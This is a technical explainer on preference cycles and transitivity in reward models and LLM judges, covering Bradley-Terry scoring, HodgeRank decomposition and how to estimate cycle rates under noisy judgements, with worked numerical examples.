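# Transitivity and Preference Cycles in Reward Models and Language Model Judges

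## From comparisons to rewards: what transitivity means and why it is assumed

Someone with transitive preferences who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. If someone with the same first two preferences instead prefers water to tea, the three drinks form a preference cycle, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. A cycle can have three or more members, and a cycle of three is called a cyclic triple.

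Transitivity is an old idea in economics and psychology. It began to matter in artificial intelligence when developers started training chatbots on preferences. They show a person or another language model two responses to the same prompt, record which one is preferred, and use many such choices to adjust the chatbot. The usual method converts the choices into one score per response, so the preferences implied by the scores cannot form a cycle. Some comparators that judge two responses side by side do produce cycles.

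### How people and models compare responses

Much of what people ask chatbots for has no single correct answer. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two commercial chatbots, and asks which is better. No program can mark either poem as correct, but a reader can choose between them. People can also often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write it themselves.

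The form of the comparison varies. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots, allows ties. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so labellers had to favour one response. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only a winner and a loser for each pair.

For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Comparisons taken from one ranking are always transitive, so we cannot tell from them whether the labeller would have made the same choices, or produced a cycle, when judging each pair separately.

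A language model can do the labeller's job, and is then called an LLM judge. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a well-known prompt for such a judge. The prompt instructs the model to compare two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and other qualities, explain its comparison briefly, and then output A, B or a tie. It also instructs the model to ignore the order of the answers. Developers do not rely on that instruction alone, because judges tend to favour a response based on its position in the prompt, which is called position bias. During training, *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the judge each pair in both orders and counts the pair as a tie if the two verdicts disagree.

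### The Bradley-Terry formula

In 1952 the statisticians Bradley and Terry published the formula that most reward models still use. It gives each item a score, r, and makes the probability that one item beats another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and A wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^-1), or about 0.73. A gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Scores of 101 and 100 also give 0.73, because only the gap matters. The gap equals the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the probability that A beats B divided by the probability that B beats A. This log-odds score can be computed for any comparator that outputs a probability, even one that doesn't assign scores to individual responses.

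A scalar reward model is a neural network that supplies the r in the formula. Developers usually start from a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one number. During training, the network scores both responses in a pair, and its weights are adjusted to reduce a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's choice. If the scores differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when the labeller chose the other. Each adjustment pushes up the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the push is stronger when the network had scored the rejected response higher.

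The network's training data contains comparisons but no correct scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and recommends judging the result by its accuracy on held-out comparisons and by the behaviour it leads to. The raw score does not measure absolute value.

### How the scores steer a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using scores from a reward model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train the language model on example answers, then train a reward model on comparisons. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Christiano and colleagues pioneered the approach in 2017 with Atari games and robots.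 Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up to language models with InstructGPT.

In the last stage, the algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the language model's distribution over responses moves away from that of a reference model, usually the version from before this stage (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*). Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards odd text that happens to score well, since the reward model is only a proxy for what people want.

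GRPO, a popular algorithm, shows why it is convenient to have a number for each response. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.82, so the results are roughly 1.2, 0 and −1.2. The language model becomes more likely to write the first response and less likely to write the third. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, point out that GRPO therefore needs a scalar reward for every sampled response. A list of which response beat which must first be converted into numbers, and the conversion puts the responses in order even if the comparisons did not give a consistent one.

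### Three kinds of comparator

A scalar reward model scores each response on its own, so ranking ten responses takes ten evaluations and a sort. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes this as still the standard reward interface in RLHF, but notes that it compresses varied preferences into a single number.

A pairwise preference model reads the prompt and two responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better. This lets it compare the responses directly, but comparing every pair among ten responses takes 45 readings, or 90 if each pair is read in both orders. Zhang and colleagues also note that the order of the two responses affects the output, and that the model remains highly asymmetric even when the order is shuffled in the training data. The model's output for A against C is not constrained by its outputs for A against B and B against C.

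A generative reward model is a language model that writes its judgement as text, often after written reasoning, for use as a training signal. The same model can serve as an LLM judge in evaluation and as a generative reward model in training. Some generative reward models give a verdict on a pair of responses, and others score a single response. *IRPM* (2026) distinguishes the two and notes that pairwise verdicts must be converted into calibrated scores before reinforcement learning can use them.

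Developers convert comparisons into rewards in several ways. A common one, according to Wang and colleagues, takes the language model's own most likely answer as a reference and uses the probability that a sampled response beats it as the reward. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), on the training of a large reasoning model, reports a coarser rule for prompts that come with a reference answer, in which the reward is 1 if the response is at least as good as the reference and 0 if it is worse. Both rules compare each response only with the reference, without testing whether two sampled responses would rank in the same order if compared directly.

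It is not clear which kind of comparator judges best. According to Lambert's textbook, generative reward models tend to trail standard ones on benchmarks. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same small language model (Llama 3.2 3B), and the generative one was clearly better at picking the preferred response on two benchmarks. Most of that advantage disappeared when they used the generative model's probabilities as rewards in reinforcement learning. Unlike a comparison of published models, the experiment controls for training data, but it covers only one small language model, and Wang and colleagues call it preliminary.

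### Transitivity for choices and for probabilities

For single choices, a comparator is transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

People and language models do not always give the same answer to the same question, however, so theorists also define transitivity for the probability of each choice. The two main versions are weak and strong:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.
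- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same conditions, A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two probabilities.

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, also lists a moderate version, in which A must beat C at least as often as the smaller of the rates at which A beats B and B beats C. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) makes explicit that the weak version is ordinary transitivity with "prefers" read as "chooses at least half the time". The weak version constrains only the direction of the preference between A and C, while the strong version also constrains its size.

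| Comparison | Probability in the example | Probability under Bradley-Terry scores that match the first two rows |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B beats C | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A beats C | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The middle column satisfies the weak version, since 0.60 is above one half, but fails the strong version, which would require at least 0.80. It contains no cycle, because A is preferred to both B and C, and B is preferred to C. Yet no set of Bradley-Terry scores can produce these numbers. The score gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, which would make the probability of preferring A to C about 0.90. Cattelan notes that the Bradley-Terry model satisfies the strong version, and the example shows that the model requires much more than an absence of cycles. A scalar reward model's poor fit to a set of comparisons therefore does not prove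 that the comparisons contain a cycle.

Part of the reason for these assumptions is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's preferences are complete (any two options can be ranked), transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant mixtures, then a single utility function represents them, and rational choice means maximising its expected value. Lambert says in his lecture that RLHF relies on this theorem to justify a scalar reward, but that essentially none of its conditions hold there, because preferences drift, depend on framing, and can become intransitive when the choice is complex. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes a more modest case for Bradley-Terry, treating it as a deliberately minimal model and noting that using it does not imply that human values are literally one number.

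There is also a statistical reason to assume transitivity. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that, under the strong version, the worst-case error in estimating the whole table of win probabilities shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of items. Under the weak and moderate versions, meaningful estimation is impossible in the same setting. The strong version helps because the probability that A beats B limits the probability that A beats C, so comparisons of one pair help estimate another. The weak version constrains only which item is favored, so the size of each probability has to be estimated from that pair's own comparisons.

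A given data set may still violate transitivity. Toyoda (2026) warns in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that results from score-based models become difficult to interpret when the assumption fails. The usual tests start from the hypothesis that transitivity holds and look for evidence against it, so a data set can pass simply because it is small. Toyoda's test starts from the hypothesis that weak transitivity fails and requires evidence to reject that hypothesis.

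### A cycle among three responses

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. Response A is accurate but impersonal. Response B is two quick sentences and omits that some cleaners damage wool. Response C is warm and careful but takes a page to reach the first instruction. A comparator picks A over B because B's advice could ruin the carpet. It picks B over C because the stain is drying and B is quicker to read. Then it picks C over A because the two are about equally accurate and C is friendlier.

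None of the three answers is best, since each loses to another. Any ranking depends on which pairs are compared. In a knockout, for example, the answer that sits out the first round wins.

A scalar reward cannot reproduce a preference cycle in which response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each more than half the time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this cycle as an example of preferences that RLHF with a single reward cannot capture.

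Researchers disagree about how to treat preference cycles. Wang and colleagues find them in the verdicts of generative reward models, call them cyclic inconsistencies, and repair them before computing rewards. Zhang and colleagues consider intransitive preference part of human judgement, so they count a scalar model's inability to express it as a defect of the model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* and fault standard RLHF for missing "the cyclic nature of human preferences."

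Cattelan's review, which predates this kind of chatbot training, allows for both readings. When engineers compare the risks of wiring faults in an aircraft, consistency is desirable, and analysts have used transitivity to check how reliable the experts are. When objects have several aspects of interest and different aspects prevail in different comparisons, choices can be systematically intransitive without anyone making a mistake. Among chatbot prompts, an arithmetic problem resembles the wiring faults, the goldfish poem looks more like the second case, and the wine stain has features of both.

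The central question about preference cycles is therefore whether a given cycle comes from an error by the comparator or reflects what people actually prefer. A developer who thinks it is an error will want to remove it from the data before training. If people's preferences really are cyclic, removing the cycle imposes a ranking they do not hold.

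## How single scores rule out cycles and how pairwise comparison lets them in

A little algebra shows why no scalar reward model can reproduce the wine-stain cycle and which sets of comparisons single scores can reproduce exactly.

### The zero-sum condition

Let s(A, B) be the log-odds score of A against B. It is positive if A wins more than half the time, negative if B does, and zero if the two are even. Swapping the responses flips the sign, so s(B, A) = −s(A, B). Under Bradley-Terry, s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B).

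The log-odds scores for a set of responses come from single scores exactly when, for every three responses,

s(A, B) + s(B, C) + s(C, A) = 0

Half of the proof is substitution. If single scores exist, the sum is (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)). Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is zero.

For the other half, suppose the sum is zero for every triple. Pick any response R and give it a score of 0. Give every other response X the score r(X) = s(X, R), its log-odds score against R. These scores must also reproduce the comparisons that don't involve R. For two other responses X and Y, the condition gives s(X, Y) + s(Y, R) + s(R, X) = 0. Since s(R, X) = −s(X, R), we get s(X, Y) = s(X, R) − s(Y, R) = r(X) − r(Y). Choosing a different R shifts all the scores by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change.

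In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove the same result for Elo ratings, the system used to rate chess players. Elo is the Bradley-Terry formula rescaled so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) also gives the condition an economic reading. Suppose swapping apples for bread and then bread for cheese always yields as much cheese as swapping apples for cheese directly. Then each good has a single price, and every exchange rate is a ratio of two prices. Taking logarithms turns those ratios into differences, like the differences between scores. A triple whose sum isn't zero is like a round trip of trades that ends in a profit, which is impossible if each good has a single price.

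Every cyclic triple breaks the condition, because all three terms are positive. A transitive triple can break it too. In the earlier example with win rates of 70%, 80% and 60%, the log-odds scores around the triple are 0.85, 1.39 and −0.41, which add up to 1.83. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are also transitive but not additive.

The proof also relies on having a score for every pair. Suppose labellers compare four responses only in a ring: A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A. The data contain no complete triple, so no triple can break the condition, but the four responses form a cycle if each beats the next. Jiang and colleagues draw a similar case with six items, in which every complete triple is consistent but the outer loop is not. A data set with only one pair of responses per prompt can't show a cycle, whatever its labellers prefer.

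### What a scalar model learns from cyclic comparisons

Developers can still train a scalar model on cyclic data and get scores. Each comparison changes a response's score in proportion to its result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the win probability the model predicted. Training settles when these changes cancel out. Butler and Whelan (2000) explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that, for the Bradley-Terry model, this happens when each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

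Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and every pair meets equally often. Each response then wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, or half overall. Equal scores predict the same overall win rate, as the best fit must, and no other score gaps fit as well because the loss is convex in the scores. The fitted model therefore gives every pair a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is 0.69, compared with 0.61 for a model that predicts the true 70%.

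When choices are perfectly consistent, the scores grow without limit. If A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, wider gaps between the scores always lower the loss. According to a 1957 condition cited by Butler and Whelan, this happens only when the items can be divided into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them. A three-way cycle can't be divided this way, so its scores stay finite. If the cycle is symmetric, the scores are equal even when every choice follows the cycle.

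In practice the three scores will differ slightly. The order A, B, C agrees with two of the majority choices in the cycle and gets C over A wrong. The order C, B, A gets only C over A right. Of the six possible orders, three agree with two choices and three agree with one, so if the differences are accidental, the scores agree with half of the choices on average. This fits what Zhang and colleagues report, that Bradley-Terry reward models do no better than random guessing on a set of cyclic preferences they built.

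If the cycle is lopsided or other responses are involved, the fitted scores can differ by more. When every pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks the responses by number of wins. To see why, suppose the fitted scores put A above B. The model then predicts that A wins more often than B does against any third response, and that A wins more than half of its comparisons with B. So A's expected wins exceed B's. In the fit, each response's expected wins equal its actual wins, so A also won more often.

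When some pairs are compared more often than others, the imbalance also affects the ranking. With 100 comparisons of A with B, 100 of B with C, and only ten of C with A, the best fit to the 70% cycle is about 0.63 for A, 0 for B and −0.63 for C. It predicts that A beats C 78% of the time, although C actually beats A 70% of the time. The apparent ranking comes entirely from how often each pair appeared in the data.

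The 2018 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues looks at eight Go programs, three of which form a cycle: a version of AlphaGo with a value network (which estimates who is winning), a version with a policy network (which proposes moves), and a program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the policy version a 59% chance against the value version, and the value version a 58% chance against Zen, so they got the likely winner wrong in two of the three pairings. Elo ranked the policy version first, the value version second and Zen third, the same order as their average win rates against one another (65%, 55% and 30%). *Deviation Ratings* (2025) lists this inability to represent cycles among Elo's known drawbacks, but notes that Elo remains popular in machine learning,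 including at Chatbot Arena.

These results assume that training can set each response's score freely. A reward model computes scores from text, using the same weights for many prompts, so it will match these results only roughly.

### What a pairwise model computes

A pairwise preference model does without single scores. It works in four steps:

1. A template joins the prompt, response 1 and response 2 into one sequence of text, with separators between them.
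2. A language model processes the whole sequence. Its attention layers let the words of the later response draw on the words of the earlier one.
3. An output layer turns the model's internal state at the last token into one number, the log-odds that response 1 is better. In another design, which Zhang and colleagues describe, the template asks for the answer "1" or "2", and the model's raw score for one chosen token serves as the number.
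4. The logistic function turns this number into a probability.

The training loss for A against B doesn't depend on the model's outputs for B against C or C against A, so it doesn't push the three log-odds scores to sum to zero.

The architecture doesn't force them to either. A scalar model processes each response separately and then subtracts, and the subtraction is what makes the sum cancel. In a pairwise model, the output can depend on how features of the two responses combine. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a simple function that behaves like this, which they call the disc game. Give each response two traits, x and y, and let

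s(A, B) = x(A) · y(B) − y(A) · x(B)

Suppose three responses are evenly spaced around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each beats the next with a log-odds score of 0.87, and the three scores sum to 2.6 around the cycle. A network that takes both responses as input can learn a function that produces such cycles from data, and preference embeddings include one by design.

A pairwise model doesn't have to produce cycles. If its training labels follow a consistent ranking and it learns them well, its outputs will be close to transitive.

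Many developers reduce position bias by running each pair in both orders and averaging. The averaged scores are always antisymmetric, meaning s(B, A) = −s(A, B), because swapping the responses only swaps the two runs. The table shows invented log-odds scores for a model that adds 0.4 to whichever response comes first.

| Comparison | Score when the first-named response comes first | Score when it comes second | Average |
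|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B over C | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| C over A | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Averaging removes the bias completely, but the averages are all positive, so the three responses still form a cycle. Averaging adjusts each pair separately, so it doesn't enforce the zero-sum condition, which applies to all three pairs together. In this example, averaging even reveals the cycle. If every pair had been presented only in alphabetical order, A would have beaten B, B would have beaten C, and A would have beaten C by 0.3, which is a consistent ranking.

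### Models that reason before judging

RM-R1, a generative reward model from 2025, writes a rubric for a chat prompt, or its own solution to a maths or coding problem, and then judges two responses against it. The Reward Reasoning Model, from the same year, also reasons at length before choosing between two responses.

Reasoning may make each verdict more accurate, but the model still makes each comparison separately, with only two of the responses in its input. If the rubric for A and B stresses accuracy and the rubric for B and C stresses speed, the model can produce the wine-stain cycle with a sensible argument for every choice. The verdict on a pair can also change between runs, so estimating a win probability from verdicts alone takes several runs per pair.

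A generative scorer takes one response at a time and writes a score, such as 7 out of 10. If the developer collects one score per response and reuses it, the ranking has no cycles. But the score may change from run to run, so if the developer asks for new scores in each comparison, the win rates can form a cycle even though the scorer never compares two responses directly.

Suppose repeated scoring gives each response one of three numbers, all equally likely: 2, 4 or 9 for A; 1, 6 or 8 for B; and 3, 5 or 7 for C. A outscores B in five of the nine equally likely combinations of their scores, B outscores C in five of nine, and C outscores A in five of nine. All three responses average 5, so a developer who averaged many runs would find a three-way tie.

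### Intransitivity from scalar models

Scalar models can also produce a cycle if a developer combines several of them by voting. Suppose three reward models score the same responses:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Model 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Each model's ranking is consistent. But models 1 and 3 prefer A to B, models 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and models 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority verdicts form a cycle. Jiang and colleagues describe the same pattern among voters, known as the Condorcet paradox.

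Averaging the models' win probabilities doesn't remove the cycle. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the three models give A probabilities of 0.88, 0.02 and 0.88 against B, an average of 0.59. The average is also 0.59 for B over C and for C over A. Averaging the scores does remove the cycle, because each response then has a single score, which here is 0 for all three. However, averaging scores gives more weight to a model with a wider spread of scores, which majority voting avoids.

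A single scalar model can also produce intransitive ties. Suppose a developer treats two responses as tied unless their scores differ by more than 0.5, and the scores are 1.0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

Statisticians have used margins like this for decades. Cattelan applies one to a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities in pairs and were allowed to answer "no preference". In the fitted model, London scores 0.998 above Stockholm, and a student reports no preference when the difference between two universities, including random variation, is smaller than about 0.15.

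A fixed margin on fixed scores cannot make strict preferences cyclic. If A beats B by more than the margin and B beats C by more than the margin, then A beats C by more than twice the margin. For the same reason, it can't produce a triple in which A ties with B, B beats C and C beats A. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) counts that pattern as a form of intransitivity, as well as ordinary cycles.

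### Splitting scores into transitive and cyclic parts

A table of log-odds scores usually contains some consistent ranking and some circular preference. Jiang and colleagues showed how to separate the two with a method now called HodgeRank, after Hodge theory, a branch of geometry. If every pair has a score, the method involves only taking averages.

Take the averaged scores from the position-bias example: 1.0 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. To get a single score for each response, average its log-odds scores against all three responses, counting 0 for its score against itself:

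- A: (0 + 1.0 − 0.1) / 3 = 0.3
- B: (−1.0 + 0 + 0.4) / 3 = −0.2
- C: (0.1 − 0.4 + 0) / 3 = −0.1

The differences between these scores form the transitive part, and whatever remains is the cyclic part.

| Comparison | Log-odds score | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| C over A | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

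The cyclic part is 0.5 for each comparison, running from A to B to C and back to A. With three responses, it always equals one third of the sum around the triple. The transitive part ranks A first, C second and B third, even though B beats C directly, because C nearly ties with A, the strongest response, while B loses heavily to A.

A circulation produces a cycle only if it is larger than every gap that runs against it. The largest opposing gap here is 0.4, so a circulation of 0.5 is just enough. In the earlier example with win rates of 70%, 80% and 60%, the circulation is 0.61, but the transitive part puts A 1.01 above C, so A still beats C.

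The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that their row-by-row products sum to zero (0.25 − 0.05 − 0.20 = 0), so their squared sizes add up. The squares of the original scores sum to 1.17, of which the transitive part contributes 0.42 and the cyclic part 0.75, or 64%. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of this cyclic remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If it is large, the data don't support a good overall ranking, though they stress that this may be an inherent feature of the data rather than error or noise. The split measures the amount of circulation but doesn't identify its cause, which could be a faulty comparator or people who really do have cyclic preferences.

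The same method works for more than three responses, with the cyclic part for A over B being the average of s(A, B) + s(B, X) + s(X, A) over every response X. Under the zero-sum condition, where every triple sums to zero, the cyclic part is zero and the single scores reproduce the whole table. The 2019 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues extends the split from finite tables to games with infinitely many possible players by replacing the averages with integrals. Huang and colleagues apply this result to language models by treating the possible responses to a prompt as the players.

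If some pairs have no comparisons, HodgeRank instead fits scores by least squares, so that their differences are as close as possible to the available data. It also splits the remainder into circulation around triples and circulation that appears only around longer loops. Jiang and colleagues use food to illustrate why this matters. People may have no consistent order among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly everyone may prefer the second group to the first. The ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them.

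Okahara and colleagues explain that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to wins and losses from cyclic data learns a distorted version of the transitive part, even if every pair meets equally often. The fit matches win probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1, while the transitive part averages log-odds, which do not. Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) describe Elo as essentially a uniform average of log-odds scores, which is exact when there is no cyclic part.

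In the worked example, the Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.28, −0.18 and −0.10, close to the transitive part's 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. With more extreme scores, the two methods can choose different winners. Suppose the log-odds scores are 4.0 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 2.0 for C over A. The transitive part puts A first, at 0.67, just ahead of C at 0.6. But A wins 98% of its comparisons with B and only 12% of those with C, while C wins 88% against A and 45% against B. C has more wins in total, so the Bradley-Terry fit puts C first.

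The transitive part also depends on which responses are in the set. Adding an exact copy of B to the worked example changes the scores to 0.475 for A, −0.15 for each copy of B and −0.175 for C, so B now ranks above C. The original comparisons are unchanged, but B's win over C now counts twice in C's average. If there were no cyclic part, adding the copy would leave the gaps between the scores unchanged. A language model that samples several near-identical responses to a prompt can therefore change the order of the others if the comparisons have a cyclic part.

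## How cycles are counted and how many chance alone produces

Even a judge that leans towards one consistent ranking will produce some cycles, because its verdicts vary. A raw count of cycles means little until we know how many would come from noise alone, and that number depends on how we count them.

### Counting cyclic triples

The most direct measure is the cycle rate per triple, the share of all sets of three responses that form a cycle. Four responses make 4 triples, and eight make 56. Each response's number of wins is enough to count the cyclic triples. In a consistent triple, exactly one response beats the other two, and a response with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Summing this over all responses gives the number of consistent triples, and the rest are cyclic. If four responses have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, two triples are consistent and two are cyclic.

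The statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith introduced this count in 1940 to test the reliability of human judges. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that they gave only simplicity and convenience as reasons for counting triples instead of longer cycles. But if every pair has a winner, the items in a longer cycle always include a cyclic triple. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle.

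The cycle count distorts how serious an error is. Suppose eight responses have a true order and the judge gets a single pair wrong. If it prefers the worst response to the best, each of the six responses in between forms a cycle with those two, so 11% of the triples are cyclic. If it swaps two neighbours, there are no cycles, because its verdicts still fit a ranking with those two reversed.

The count also ignores the margin of each win. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and a few built-in cyclic preferences. A test based on the number of cyclic triples detected the cyclic preferences in 8% of runs, while a test that used the margins detected them in 82%.

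A cycle rate of zero doesn't show that a judge is good. A judge that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle, provided the lengths differ. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shuffles the candidates at random and reports every comparison according to that shuffle. This method produces no cycles, but its ranking on each run is unrelated to the others.

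### How often a noisy judge produces a cycle

If a judge decides each pair by flipping a fair coin, there are eight equally likely sets of verdicts on three responses. Two of them are cycles, one in each direction, so the expected cycle rate is 25%.

Now suppose the true order is A, B, C and the judge follows it with probability p on each comparison, independently. There are two ways to get a cycle:

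- A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with probability p × p × (1 − p).
- B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p.

If three responses have a true ranking and a judge independently picks the better response in each pair with probability p, the triple is cyclic with probability p(1 − p). A judge that is right 90% of the time therefore makes 9% of triples cyclic, and one that is right 99% of the time makes about 1% cyclic.

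A judge with the same error rate on every pair is as likely to confuse A with C as A with B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors are less likely when the gap between two scores is wider. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A beats C 69% of the time. With one verdict per pair, this judge produces a cycle 22% of the time, close to the 25% from coin flips, even though its underlying scores are transitive. If A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, A beats C 98.8% of the time and the cycle rate falls to 2%.

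One formula covers all of these cases. Go round the loop and let a, b and c be the amounts by which the probabilities of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A exceed one half. If the verdicts are independent,

probability of a cycle = 1/4 + ab + bc + ca

If the judge's underlying preferences are cyclic, so that each response beats the next more than half the time, then a, b and c are all positive and the cycle rate is above 25%. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the rate can't exceed 25%. Under weak stochastic transitivity, it can reach 50%, which happens when A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C half the time. The earlier example with win rates of 70%, 80% and 60% satisfies the weak version and produces a cycle 26% of the time.

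If a developer reruns the same triple many times and it forms a cycle in more than half of the runs, the judge's underlying preferences are cyclic. A rate below 25% rules this out, and a rate between 25% and 50% is possible with or without cyclic preferences.

Taking the majority of several verdicts per pair reduces chance cycles, but only slightly unless the judge is already fairly reliable. With three votes per pair, the cycle rate falls from 9% to 2.7% for a judge that is right 90% of the time, but only from 24% to 23% for one that is right 60% of the time.

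### The direction of a cycle

A cycle among three responses can run in two directions, and the balance between them carries information that the rate leaves out. The odds of a cycle from A to B to C and back, as against the reverse, are

[P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A)] / [P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C)]

The logarithm of this ratio is s(A, B) + s(B, C) + s(C, A), the sum of log-odds scores around the triple. Under the Bradley-Terry model this sum is zero, so the two cycle directions are equally likely. In the example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 69%, each direction has a probability of 11%.

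Rerunning the triple and keeping only the runs that form a cycle can test whether the judge is a noisy Bradley-Terry chooser. If it is, about half the cycles should run each way, and the chance that six cycles all run the same way is 1 in 32. At a cycle rate of 22%, collecting six cycles takes about 27 reruns, or roughly 80 verdicts.

A cycle that keeps recurring in one direction is therefore evidence against Bradley-Terry noise, but other kinds of noise can favour one direction. The judge that is right 90% of the time on every pair produces nine cycles in which C beats A for every one in the opposite direction, even though its errors are only noise around a consistent order. The direction test is most useful alongside the cycle rate, since this judge forms a cycle in only 9% of reruns.

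Both tests need independent verdicts. A language model's temperature setting controls how random its output is, and at zero the model nearly always repeats itself. Ten reruns at temperature zero may reproduce one accidental cycle ten times. Pokharel and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0.1, which is not much better.

### Why larger sets contain more cycles

Cycle incidence per prompt is the share of prompts whose responses contain at least one cycle. Many developers would rather know this than how many triples are cyclic. The incidence rises quickly with the number of responses, because each new response adds triples that could be cyclic.

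For the judge that is right 90% of the time, the probability that a set of responses contains a cycle can be calculated exactly by adding the responses one at a time, from best to worst. If the verdicts so far form a consistent ranking, a new response avoids creating a cycle only when the responses it beats all rank below those it loses to. For the third response, the probability is 0.81 for beating neither, 0.09 for beating only the lower one and 0.01 for beating both, or 0.91 in total. The total is 0.82 for the fourth response and 0.74 for the fifth. Multiplying these totals gives the probability that the whole set has no cycle.

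| Responses per prompt | Triples | Prompts with a cycle, coin-flipping judge | Judge right 90% of the time | Judge right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 9% | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| 5 | 10 | 88% | 45% | 6% |
| 8 | 56 | over 99.9% | 88% | 19% |

The 99% judge has a cycle on 19% of prompts with eight responses each, while the 90% judge has a cycle on only 9% of prompts with three responses each. Comparing these rates directly would wrongly favor the 90% judge, because the number of responses per prompt also affects the cycle rate.

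Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, report both measures for the same verdicts. They had four language models compare summaries from eight systems on each of 30 documents. When Llama 3.1 70B judged coherence, 0.8% of triples were cyclic, but 33% of documents had at least one cycle. A judge that is equally reliable on every document also produces such a gap, as the last row of the table shows, so the gap alone doesn't support Gupta and Kumar's conclusion that the low overall rate masks inconsistency on particular documents. The spread between documents is stronger evidence for their conclusion. With another judge, Mistral Small, 30% of the triples on the worst document were cyclic, compared with about 2% on the median document.

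Cycle rate per triple is easier to compare across sets of different sizes, because it does not automatically grow with the number of items. If a developer samples responses to a prompt from the same language model, the expected rate is the same for three responses as for thirty. But the rate depends on how far apart the responses are in quality. Pokharel and colleagues prove that when Bradley-Terry scores are equally spaced, so that each new item extends the range, the rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/n² for n items. It falls because most triples in a large set contain at least one very easy comparison.

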